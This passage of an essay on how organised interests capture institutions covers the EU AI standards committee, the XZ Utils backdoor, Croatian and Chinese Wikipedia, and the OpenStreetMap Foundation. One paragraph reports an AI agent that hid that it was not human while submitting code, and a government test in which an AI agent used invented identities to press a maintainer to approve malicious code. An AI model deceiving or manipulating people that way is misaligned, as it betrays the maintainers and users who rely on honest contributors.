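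The European Commission also pointed to the role of smaller interests inside the committee. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment standards, which are among the most important. ETUC has chaired the inclusiveness group since it was created in January 2023. The group meets monthly, ran the membership survey and proposed measures to widen participation. It also helps produce a public newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. But the group has no power over confidentiality, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details of a standard to their national body.

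### Common specifications as an alternative

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. The case for using this power is strongest for questions of value, such as how much discrimination a system may show before it becomes unlawful. Officials who answer to elected institutions would then make the choice, and critics could challenge it as a public act. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) similarly argues that lawmakers should not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. BEUC also wants the Commission to be able to insist that a standard be drafted only within the European bodies, which would limit the influence of ISO and IEC texts.

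The Commission prefers to rely on JTC 21, arguing that the committee's standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. In February 2026 it had no plans for common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime it might issue guidance to fill gaps. If the Commission did write its own specifications, its officials would still need technical advice, much of it from the same companies, and lobbyists would target them instead. But the Commission, rather than JTC 21, would have to defend the result.

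### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and one working group's agendas and minutes, then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. In August the Commission answered that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. The internal platform records only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

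The complaint called for affiliations, minutes and working documents to be published, for consultants to declare their interests and clients, and for a better balance of interests. These requests were modelled on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK).

The Commission replied that its expert-group rules would not suit a standards committee. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI systems, and their expertise. This is a good argument against banning members with conflicts, but not against naming them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. The two bodies earn money from standards, so publishing drafts might cost them sales, but it is hard to see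 how publishing a list of members and their employers would. A few national bodies already publish one.

The Commission also argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the 2024 judgment on access therefore did not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. But Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, noted in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

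She closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. The official summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three reasons. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. Her office's announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with that request.

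The Ombudsman's finding is about the Commission's supervision. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and she did not rule on whether companies dominate JTC 21 or whether its drafts favour them. Her suggestions also do not oblige the committee to name its members or their clients.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish drafting six of the most delayed standards. This restriction keeps out anyone who might join just to sway the text, but it also favours those who had the resources to be active already.

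In February 2026 the Commission said it was still concerned about the delay, and it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the Act. Even a standard that meets the new target will have no legal effect until the Commission assesses it and cites it in the Official Journal.

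## The takeover of XZ Utils, an open-source project

The volunteer who ran XZ Utils, a free, open-source program for compressing files, was short of time, like the non-profits that struggled to follow JTC 21's work. Someone using the name "Jia Tan" took advantage of this to become his co-maintainer, with the right to accept changes to the project and publish releases. In February 2024, after more than two years of useful work, Tan published a release containing hidden code (a backdoor) that could have given an outsider control of other people's computers.

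### One maintainer and many dependents

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008, with help from others, and had maintained XZ Utils since 2009. The format makes files about 30 per cent smaller than the older gzip, and developers came to use it widely to distribute software. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu used XZ Utils. Both are Linux distributions, which are operating systems built from thousands of separate projects.

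Several distributions also connected XZ Utils to OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH did not need XZ Utils, but the distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which starts and stops a machine's services, and systemd used part of XZ Utils. A change to a compression tool could therefore affect who could log in to a server. Yet *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), a study of the attack, reports that the project's chat channel had only about ten active members.

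### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

The software engineer Russ Cox used public emails and code records to reconstruct the human side of the attack. His *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins on 29 October 2021, when Tan sent the project a first patch, or proposed change, which added a harmless settings file for text editors. Tan sent more patches, and Collin accepted the first of them in February 2022. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, counts more than 500 patches by Tan across several projects, so anyone who looked Tan up would have found a busy contributor.

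In late April 2022 someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that one of Tan's patches was still pending. Collin had already accepted four others. In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role.

The emails then became harsher. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote on 7 June. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He added that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens replied, "I am sorry about your mental health issues", but said that "the community desires more" and that Collin should hand over part of the work. A day later Kumar asked Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" On 29 June Collin told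 the list that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

The handover was gradual. By September 2022 Tan was announcing plans for the next release. In November Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that reached them both, and by the end of December Tan could add changes to the code directly. Cox dates the first release Tan built to March 2023. Tan also set up the project's pages on GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss code, and put Tan's own email address on the form for reporting problems. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to GitHub too.

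Collin, whose username is Larhzu, writes on his page about the incident that only he ever had access to the main website and the original code repository.

### The backdoor and its discovery

On 23 February 2024 Tan added the malicious code, disguised as test files, and the next day published version 5.6.0. Tan then emailed a developer at Fedora, another distribution, to get it included. When testers ran into errors, Tan explained them away and published a corrected version, 5.6.1, on 9 March. By then time was short, because on 5 March the systemd project had accepted a change that would stop systemd from loading XZ Utils, which would apparently have defeated the backdoor. The developer who proposed the change had no known connection to the attack.

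An account named "Hans Jansen" asked Debian on 25 March to adopt the new version. The account had appeared once before, in 2023, with a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on. Two more unknown accounts backed the request. Thorsten Glaser, a Debian contributor, objected to an outsider making such a large update and asked the package's usual maintainer, "Are you well?" One of the accounts replied that fixing the bug mattered more than "a policy debate", and that the maintainer had not uploaded anything in five years. Debian adopted the version on 27 March. Glaser's question was sensible, but Debian's lack of an active maintainer gave the accounts an argument for going ahead, much as Collin's slowness had in 2022.

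Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who worked on database software, uncovered the backdoor the following day after noticing that remote logins on his test systems were using a lot of processing power. In his public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he showed that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and noted that he was not a security researcher. According to Dark Reading's *Attacker Social-Engineered Backdoor Code Into XZ Utils*, only test and beta versions of Fedora, Debian, Kali, openSUSE and Arch Linux contained the backdoor at that point. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

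Few cases offer such clear evidence that someone used a position against a project's purpose, since no user of a compression tool wants a hidden way into their server. Tan captured the project's releases but not the whole project. Tan ran the releases for about a year and abused them for less than five weeks, while Collin kept the original code repository and could undo the damage within days.

### Why the usual checks failed

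Open-source projects normally judge newcomers by their work, and Tan's was mostly good. Przymus and Durieux examined 1,020 commits, or recorded changes to the code, and report that only eight were malicious. Tan contributed more documentation and translation than program code. Such work attracts little scrutiny but shows up in the record as steady activity. Tan also reviewed other people's code competently. Przymus and Durieux conclude that even in hindsight this pattern is hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic volunteer's, so stricter demands for a good track record would not have kept Tan out.

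The pressure was equally hard to recognise, because the complaints were partly true and real users get impatient too. Kumar pointed out that an important release was seven years old, and Collin himself wrote that "my resources are too limited". Przymus and Durieux found eight new people on the mailing list during this period, in addition to 29 earlier ones, and six of the eight were active at no other time. But they could not establish any direct link between those accounts and Tan.

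Kumar and Ens would have looked suspicious to anyone who searched for them. Cox, citing the journalist Brian Krebs, notes that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data. But a maintainer who can't keep up with his patches is unlikely to have time to research the people complaining about the delays. The attacker benefited from Collin's exhaustion, which gave Collin a good reason to share his powers and left him less able to check the person he shared them with.

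Much of Tan's early help also took place in private. Collin said that Tan had been "helping a lot off-list", and helsleym (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, observed in *A backdoor in xz* that this made Tan's activities harder to audit.

The most obvious missing safeguard was an independent second reviewer. Once Tan became a maintainer, the only other person with the authority to check a release was Collin, who had handed over the releases because he was short of time. Collin was active in the final weeks and worked on many of the changes without noticing the backdoor.

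A second person reading the public code might also have missed the backdoor, because Tan put one essential piece only in the package that distributions downloaded. Such packages routinely contain extra files, so the difference did not look odd. A reviewer would have found it only by rebuilding the package from the public code and accounting for every discrepancy. A two-person rule for releases would need to require that comparison, and a second person whom the first had not brought in.

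### Who was behind it

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. Fortune (2024) called the attack probably state-sponsored, and the patience and technical skill it required fit that view but don't prove it. In The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack*, Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said nothing yet showed whether a state, a criminal group or a single rogue developer was responsible.

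Securelist sets out three possibilities. A small team may have planned the whole campaign, or one person may have run all the identities. Or Tan may have been a genuine contributor whom others recruited or manipulated in early 2024, and Kumar and Ens may simply have been rude. Tan's malicious commits came at different hours from most of the earlier work, which fits the third possibility, but a second person using the account or one person in a hurry would explain the difference equally well.

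The supporting accounts make the innocent explanation less likely. Kumar, Ens and Tan made similar mistakes in English, although their names suggested three different parts of the world. The Intercept found that where such accounts used Proton Mail, their encryption keys dated from the day of their first post or a few days earlier. Users can replace their keys, so the addresses may be older, but it would be quite a coincidence for several strangers to appear, all push for the same thing and then vanish. If the accounts were sockpuppets, the campaign had begun by the spring of 2022.

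Kurt Baumgartner of Kaspersky told Dark Reading that login records and network traffic data could help settle the question. Collin has promised an article on how the backdoor got into his releases, but according to his page it is still unfinished.

### Approaches to other projects

On 15 April 2024, two non-profits, the OpenJS Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), warned that XZ Utils might not be the only target. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of similar emails sent under different names to OpenJS, which hosts projects in the programming language JavaScript. The senders wanted OpenJS to update a popular project to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities", and to make them maintainers although they had contributed little to it. OpenJS refused. It also saw a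 suspicious pattern at two projects it did not host, and reported it to the US government's cybersecurity agency.

These attempts failed, and they were cruder than the approach to Collin because the senders asked for power before doing much work. Ginn and Arasaratnam did not identify the senders or say that the same people were behind the XZ Utils takeover. Their list of warning signs includes false urgency, endorsements from unknown people, and messages that make a maintainer feel inadequate.

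Most of the well-documented attacks of 2025 and 2026 used a quicker method, which was to deceive a maintainer who already had the project's trust. Attackers published malicious versions of the JavaScript packages debug and chalk this way in September 2025, and of axios, which developers download more than 100 million times a week, in March 2026. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* attributes all three compromises to one group linked to North Korea, with "medium confidence", and describes its motive as financial. According to figures AWS cites from the security firm Wiz, the malicious versions of debug and chalk affected roughly one in ten cloud computing environments within two hours.

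The axios maintainer Jason Saayman published an account of how he was deceived, which Willison (2026) quotes. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, copying the founder's likeness, and invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace. A mailing-list post by Solar Designer (2026) reproduces more of the account, including a staged video meeting and the attackers' access to Saayman's computer. In September 2026, the Rust programming language's security team warned of fake video calls aimed at its team members and the owners of popular packages. Kovacs (2026), in *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls*, reports that the techniques matched North Korean ones.

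AWS groups these cases with XZ Utils as attacks that use up a trusted position in one go. That is true of the final step, but the axios attackers used Saayman's reputation for a single release, whereas Tan built a reputation and helped run the project. Stealing access is different from capture, and requiring a second approver for each release would protect better against theft than against capture, because a thief would have to deceive two people at once. AWS also reports slower campaigns, in which attackers publish a useful package and maintain it for weeks or months, but it names no examples.

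AI may make it faster and easier to build the kind of record that took Tan months. An agent calling itself "Kai Gritun" proposed more than 100 changes to open-source projects in two weeks, without disclosing that it was not human, and got some of them accepted. It then emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, according to Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, which describes no malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a British government test in July 2026 in which an AI agent used invented identities to press a real maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

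### Money, reviewers and releases since 2024

Ginn and Arasaratnam call good support for maintainers the "primary deterrent" against takeovers. They point to Alpha-Omega, a security programme that Microsoft, Google and Amazon fund, and to Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund. In 2026 AWS and other companies committed $12.5 million to defending open-source software against AI-driven attacks. They also joined the Linux Foundation in launching Akrites, an initiative with the same purpose.

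There is little evidence that paid help makes a maintainer harder to wear down, though the idea seems plausible. Ginn and Arasaratnam write that Alpha-Omega's money had a "proven impact" on two JavaScript projects, but they give no figures, and OpenJS was among the recipients. AWS reports what the companies contributed but not how many projects gained a second maintainer. Collin opened an account for donations in January 2025, but he cannot accept any from people in Finland because of the country's fundraising law.

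Funding also gives the donor influence. A company that paid most of a project's costs could openly demand changes and threaten to stop paying. The members would know who was pressuring them and could argue or look for other money, whereas Collin didn't know there was a threat to respond to. But if they could not afford to lose the funder, they might find an open demand harder to refuse than an anonymous complaint.

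The two foundations advise projects to have a second developer check every change before accepting it, including changes from maintainers, and to limit who can publish releases. They also suggest periodically reviewing the list of maintainers and asking whether anyone has met them. They concede that none of this will stop a persistent attacker. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* goes further, proposing several reviewers for each software component, tests in isolation and a public log of who signed what. It argues that these measures would have made the XZ attack much harder, which is plausible but untested. The reviewers would also have to come from a community that had left one man to maintain XZ Utils.

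People disagree about whether to examine contributors or their work. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government meeting on software security in July 2025 stressed the importance of knowing who had developed a program. Another reader in the LWN discussion argued that auditing people was pointless, because even a real person using their real name might be acting under threat or have lost control of an account. The reader said projects should make their releases easier to check instead. Checking releases is probably more practical for a small project, since a computer can do much of the comparing and contributors can stay anonymous.

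Within days of Freund's discovery, Arch Linux began building XZ Utils from the public code instead of Tan's package, and the makers of another operating system, Haiku, made a similar switch. This keeps out code hidden only in the package, as the last piece of Tan's backdoor was, but it would not stop an attacker who hid everything in the public code.

XZ Utils recovered well. Collin reviewed nearly three years of commits and published clean releases on 29 May 2024, and a long-standing contributor became the second maintainer. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who interacted with the project after the discovery, compared with 19 active developers in the weeks before it. Most came because the attack had made XZ Utils famous, so other small projects cannot expect the same help before anything goes wrong.

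## Ten years of administrator control at Croatian Wikipedia

A small group of administrators spent years using Croatian Wikipedia to promote the views of Croatia's far right. Editors began complaining about the people in charge in about 2007, but Wikipedia's wider volunteer community did not ban the leading figure until November 2020. Croatian Wikipedia took far longer to recover than XZ Utils, which had clean releases again two months after Freund found the backdoor.

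The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that operates Wikipedia, commissioned an outside expert to examine the case and published the assessment in June 2021. The expert concluded that the group had controlled the edition from at least 2011 to 2020, and called this "project capture".

### Who can do what on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions. They share a few basic principles, such as neutrality, but each writes most of its own rules and chooses its own officers. Anyone can edit, and some editors also hold extra powers.

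| Role | Main powers |
|---|---|
| Editor | Writes and changes articles, joins discussions and, if local rules allow, votes |
| Administrator | Deletes pages, protects them from changes and blocks people from editing |
| Bureaucrat | Makes people administrators or removes them |
| Checkuser | Sees technical data about accounts, such as the internet addresses behind them, in order to find sockpuppets |
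| Steward | Holds special powers across all editions, after an election open to volunteers from any of them |

The local officers are supposed to check one another. If someone becomes an administrator with the help of sockpuppets, a checkuser can expose the false accounts and a bureaucrat can remove the administrator. This fails if the checkuser and the bureaucrat are the administrator's friends. The Foundation's staff can ban a person from all its sites, but they rarely intervene in how an edition governs itself.

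### How the group took over the offices

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) uses interviews to reconstruct how the group worked. The founders of Croatian Wikipedia became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled that their leader cared more about the cohesion of an inner circle than about building an encyclopedia. For a time this leader was "practically the only active bureaucrat", and newcomers could rise only through personal ties to the inner circle.

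Another leading administrator set up private chat channels, including on Discord and Telegram. According to a steward, this administrator "installed a bunch of friendly admins" and two checkusers, one of whom eventually fabricated technical data as proof of innocence. A former editor said the group settled its positions in private and then presented them on the site as a consensus.

Editors on many Wikipedias talk privately, sometimes for good reasons, such as gathering evidence before accusing someone. The steward objected to making decisions about the project in private. The steward thought private cliques pose little danger on a mature edition, where other people already hold power and are hard to dislodge.

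Friendly checkusers were especially valuable to the group because it relied on sockpuppets. In *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article for Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, Smallbones (2021) identifies the group's leader as the user Kubura and quotes a volunteer investigator who said Kubura had an "army of socks". Investigators eventually attributed about 80 accounts to him. According to the Foundation's assessment, the group used sockpuppets in both elections and discussions. In 2014 fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month on Croatian Wikipedia, so a few extra votes could matter a great deal. Under the coin-toss model, a dozen would usually decide an evenly divided vote among 50 regular editors.

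The administrators also blocked their critics. Croatian Wikipedia had no written policy on when they could block someone. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that the administrators behaved like "medieval lords" who feared nothing except an argument with another administrator. The same editor recalled an administrator blocking someone for hate speech after that person pointed out the site's far-right bias. Another interviewee said administrators repeatedly deleted edits on gay and transgender topics, citing minor faults of language or style.

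The group apparently consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to the assessment quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. Many of their articles matched the positions of radical-right parties, but this does not prove that any party instructed them. The case for capture doesn't require party instructions, because an informal clique also counts as an organised interest, and this one coordinated, kept control for years and shut out dissent.

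The start of the capture is harder to date, as is usual with slow infiltration. The Croatian columnist Jurica Pavičić placed the takeover in 2009, two years before the period the assessment covers, and the first complaints came even earlier.

### What happened to the articles

The best-known example of how the group used its power is the article on Jasenovac, the third-largest concentration camp in Europe during the Second World War. The Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state, ran the camp, and their regime massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian edition called it a collection and labour camp.

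That description was misleading but partly true. The historian Hrvoje Klasić told reporters in 2018 that Jasenovac had partly been a labour camp, but that calling it only that repeated Ustaše propaganda. The article also gave the much lower victim counts of known Holocaust deniers the same weight as historians' estimates. A reader new to the subject could easily have mistaken this for the neutrality Wikipedia requires.

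The bias did not affect every subject equally. In a 2011 study by Kubelka and Šoštarić, 24 specialists compared 250 articles from Croatian Wikipedia with their counterparts in the national encyclopedia. They judged 91 per cent of the Wikipedia articles neutral, against 98 per cent in the encyclopedia, and Wikipedia had fewer errors in the natural sciences. Because the study dates from the start of the period, it can't show how much worse the articles became. In 2013 Croatia's education minister, Željko Jovanović, advised pupils and students to use other sources, including the English Wikipedia. This was sound advice for history, but probably less necessary for physics.

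### Why Serbian Wikipedia seemed to escape

The assessment partly blamed Wikipedia's separate editions for Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian, whose speakers can understand one another. A joint Serbo-Croatian edition already existed when each group founded its own in 2002 and 2003. The separate editions let people sort themselves by political outlook, and editors lost colleagues who would have challenged them. Kharazian and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions arose from the same split and nobody appeared to have captured them.

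To find out what else had differed, the researchers interviewed 15 people in 2022, for just over an hour on average. Five had worked mainly on Croatian Wikipedia, four on Serbian and one on English. The other five, including stewards and a member of the Foundation's staff, were familiar with many editions. The interviews suggested three possible causes.

The first was the edition's value as a target. The Croatian and Serbian editions each had visits from about four million devices a month, compared with two million for Serbo-Croatian and one million for Bosnian. A nationalist also had more to gain from an edition whose readers identified with the nation. One interviewee called the Serbo-Croatian edition a place "for outcasts", and people who knew it found it the least quarrelsome of the four.

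Serbian Wikipedia was just as attractive a target, but it had been much more willing to share power. One of its founders made people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats after two. A bad appointment does less harm where there are many officers with different views, so these quick promotions were less reckless than Jia Tan's takeover of XZ Utils might suggest. Tan had only one colleague to get past. An editor who knew Serbian Wikipedia described its community as split "50-50" between liberals and right-wingers, and another thought the mixture had kept disputes from escalating.

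The third cause was that administrators governed by their own judgement instead of written rules. Serbian Wikipedia had a procedure for removing administrators, and voters needed accounts that had been active for at least three months and had enough recent edits. In June 2021, the Croatian page about administrators still contained only a general description, a quotation from Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales and a list of names. Serbia also had a Wikimedia chapter, a registered non-profit that supports the movement locally. Chapters tend to stay out of disputes over articles, but their public work brings in people who might notice a takeover.

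The interviews are good evidence of how the group operated, since people who had been on Croatian Wikipedia at different times described the same closed circle. They are weaker evidence of why it succeeded, because the interviewees generally saw capture as a threat and already knew the outcome. Two former administrators said to have played key roles did not reply to interview requests. None of the three researchers was fluent in the languages, so they interviewed in English and used machine translation to check what they heard against the editions' discussion pages.

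A comparison of two editions also can't separate causes that occurred together. Serbian Wikipedia had more open offices, more written rules, a chapter, a larger population of speakers and 318 active editors a month, compared with 181 at the Croatian edition. Any of these differences might have been decisive. The bare page from June 2021 could also be a result of the capture as well as a cause of it, because administrators with unlimited power have little reason to write rules limiting it. Kharazian and colleagues expect a medium risk where an edition has either open offices or firm rules but not both, and neither of their two main cases fits that description.

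Events have since made the comparison less clear. On 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six Serbian Wikipedia editors from all its projects. Three were administrators, and two of those were also bureaucrats (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026, *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*). In 2024 the magazine Vreme had reported on nationalist slant in Serbian Wikipedia's articles about the Yugoslav wars. In 2025 the magazine Radar found pro-government language in its articles about Serbia's anti-corruption protests.

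The bans do not prove that anyone captured Serbian Wikipedia. The Foundation gave no reasons, and an experienced editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six had no apparent connection and included both supporters and opponents of the government. But the 2021 assessment had warned that the Serbian edition was susceptible to nationalist bias. The edition may have been less resistant to capture than it looked, or it may have become less open over time. By April 2026 it had only 11 active administrators for more than 713,000 articles.

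### Why complaints failed and what finally worked

Critics of the Croatian administrators had appealed for years to the wider Wikimedia community. They opened at least three "requests for comment", one of them in 2013, on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all editions discuss shared problems. These public discussions produced many complaints but no remedy. The assessment described the "evident failure" of this system and the lack of an adequate alternative. A similar appeal about Azerbaijani Wikipedia ended in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator, although a steward acknowledged that the edition's problems went deeper.

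Several things worked against the critics. Each edition had a right to run its own affairs, and the Croatian group could claim to be exercising that right. Many of the people who would have outvoted the group had left or been blocked, and few outsiders could read the disputed articles. The Foundation was also little help. Jan Eissfeldt, its head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks", particularly the risks of having separate editions for such similar languages.

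The global ban policy also had a gap. Maggie Dennis, a vice-president of the Foundation, pointed out that volunteers can ban someone from every project only if several communities have already banned that person. This makes it hard to globally ban an administrator who controls one edition and behaves well on the others or never visits them.

In November 2020, another request for comment finally ended in a global ban for Kubura. The volunteer who had spoken of an army of sockpuppets told Smallbones that he helped because of the whitewashing of history and the crackdown on dissent. But the sockpuppets were probably the stronger evidence, because people who don't know Croatian can still compare when and from where accounts edit. Other members of the group lost their administrator rights in March 2021. One of them had edited a far-right website and cited his own articles from it as reliable sources.

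Volunteers banned the administrator three months before the expert began work in February 2021. The Record wrongly reported that the Foundation imposed the ban after an investigation. Smallbones later wrote that the volunteers deserved all the credit, after ten years of trying "with little help" from the Foundation. He thought the assessment might still help shorten the process to three or four years next time.

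Some of the damage outlasted the group. Basic rules for administrators were in place by July 2022, but a policy on blocking was still a proposal that October. A new administrator told Kharazian and colleagues that fighting vandalism left too little time for writing rules. From 2020 to early 2022, more than 200 people a month made at least five edits, but by July 2024 this had fallen to about 135. But a long-standing editor said that "you can actually work now", and that the new administrators had welcomed an article on minority languages which the old ones would never have allowed.

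The assessment warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. It recommended that the Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions elect their administrators jointly and consider merging. Joint elections would make it harder for one clique to appoint its friends, but would also give a well-organised clique a say in four editions at once. A merger would meet stronger resistance. One reader of Smallbones's article objected that Croatian and Serbian were not variants of one language. Croatian Wikipedia remains a separate edition.

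### The bans at Chinese Wikipedia

Three months after publishing the Croatian assessment, the Foundation itself banned seven Chinese Wikipedia users and removed the administrator powers of 12 more. In a statement of 13 September 2021, reproduced in Global Voices' *Behind Chinese Wikipedia user ban* (2021), the Foundation said it had acted after "long and deep investigations". Four of the 12 had been among the site's ten most active administrators.

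The Foundation was concerned about an unrecognised group of almost 300 users called Wikimedians of Mainland China. Dennis, who signed the statement, wrote that some users had been "physically harmed as a result of such infiltration", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). She gave no details, and called the Foundation's response "radical". China had blocked Wikipedia completely since 2019, so mainland editors already had to get around the block.

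Some evidence reached the public by other routes, including screenshots from a mainland chat group in which members discussed whether to report Hong Kong editors to the national security police. The two sides had fought over articles on the 2019 protests. Other reports accused the banned users of interfering in administrator elections and promoting Beijing's views. One banned user, Techyan, told Fast Company that no one had suffered physical harm. He called the bans censorship and "discrimination", and blamed them on politically motivated complaints from Hong Kong and Taiwan.

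The screenshots are good evidence of intimidation, which can silence opponents as effectively as a block. But the public record doesn't establish that the group controlled Chinese Wikipedia's decisions the way Kubura's circle controlled the Croatian edition's. The Foundation may have had evidence of such control and kept it private to protect witnesses. Techyan and other banned editors later built a rival encyclopedia from a copy of Chinese Wikipedia, which is open to readers in China and has to obey the government's censors.

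### Who checks the outside authority?

When a group holds every local office, an appeal to outsiders may be the only remedy left. Many editors still dislike the Foundation's bans, because its staff can remove people a community elected, without showing that community the evidence. This can look like another form of control, by employees the editors did not choose.

In 2019 the Foundation banned an English Wikipedia administrator, Fram, for a year. In replies collected in Wikipedia's *Community response to the Wikimedia Foundation's ban of Fram/Official statements*, the Foundation said that such investigations usually take about four weeks and involve extensive staff review. It would not say who had complained. The Signpost reported that an Italian contributor, whom the Foundation banned on another occasion, learned of the ban only when locked out. After the Serbian bans, a board member of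 Serbia's Wikimedia chapter said that neither he nor the chapter knew how the decision had been made. Within two days, editors had proposed an open letter to the Foundation.

The Wikimedia Foundation has serious reasons to keep complainants' names secret. Few people would report users who may be working for a government if the Foundation published the names of those who complained. Saudi Arabia arrested two Arabic Wikipedia contributors in 2020, and courts sentenced them to 32 and 8 years in prison. In December 2022 the Foundation banned 16 users in the Middle East and North Africa, including seven Arabic Wikipedia administrators, for what it described as propaganda by people with a conflict of interest. Democracy for the Arab World Now, a human rights group, accused the Saudi government of controlling the banned users.

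But secrecy also prevents a community from telling a justified ban from a mistaken one. The Croatian case was easier to judge because volunteers had argued it in public and an independent expert later reported findings with examples from the articles. Eissfeldt suggested that where publication would endanger someone, the Foundation might have to work through stewards or other trusted users. If stewards could examine the evidence in confidence, at least people the volunteers had elected would have seen it, though they would still rely largely on what the staff chose to show them.

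Communities with enough active administrators should need rescuing less often, but even the largest edition, English Wikipedia, is losing them. It first fell below 500 active administrators in 2019 and had 411 in April 2026, according to Bluerasberry and colleagues. In March 2026 its editors banned using AI language models to write or rewrite articles, except for basic copy-editing and translation, partly to save volunteers from cleaning up the results. The ban gives administrators clear grounds for removing such text, but someone has to spot it first, and an organised group could produce a lot of it.

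The outside authority can also be pressured. In November 2026 Russia's Prosecutor General's Office warned the Foundation that it might declare it an "undesirable organisation". The office accused the Foundation of trying to destabilise the country but offered no evidence, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026). The designation would block the Foundation's websites in Russia and put Russians who deal with it at legal risk, including those living abroad. A Russian editor who saw a clique taking over an edition might then have to break the law to ask the Foundation for help.

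## The mass sign-up at the OpenStreetMap Foundation, and citizen science

Critics took more than ten years to remove the group that controlled Croatian Wikipedia. When a suspicious wave of new members joined the OpenStreetMap Foundation, volunteers reported it to the board within five days, before any of the newcomers could vote.

OpenStreetMap is a map of the world that anyone can edit, and anyone may reuse its data under an open licence. Individual volunteers started it, but companies now also employ teams to edit it. The OpenStreetMap Foundation, a small non-profit company registered in Britain, raises money, runs servers, owns the trademarks and enforces the licence. Its members have no special say over the map, according to its *Membership* page, so a group that captured the foundation would gain its money and legal powers but could not simply dictate what mappers draw. In the foundation's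 *Board/Minutes/2021-02-S2S/Discuss paid votes* (2021), board members thought such a group might try to eliminate a competitor, take the money, or use the trademarks and licence to sue people who relied on the data.

Members elect a board of seven by ranking the candidates. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a threshold that depends on the number of votes and seats. Surplus votes, and votes for eliminated candidates, pass to the voters' next choices. In 2018 anyone could become a voting member for £15 a year, even if they had never edited the map.

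### One hundred applications in a day

On 15 November 2018, a month before the annual board election, 100 people applied to join the OpenStreetMap Foundation, which had about 1,040 members. The foundation's timeline, *100 new OSMF membership accounts on 2018.11.15*, links most of the applicants' email addresses to one internet address belonging to GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *GlobalLogic* page, the company had edited the map for Apple and the ride-hailing firm Grab, and other mappers had complained about the quality of its work.

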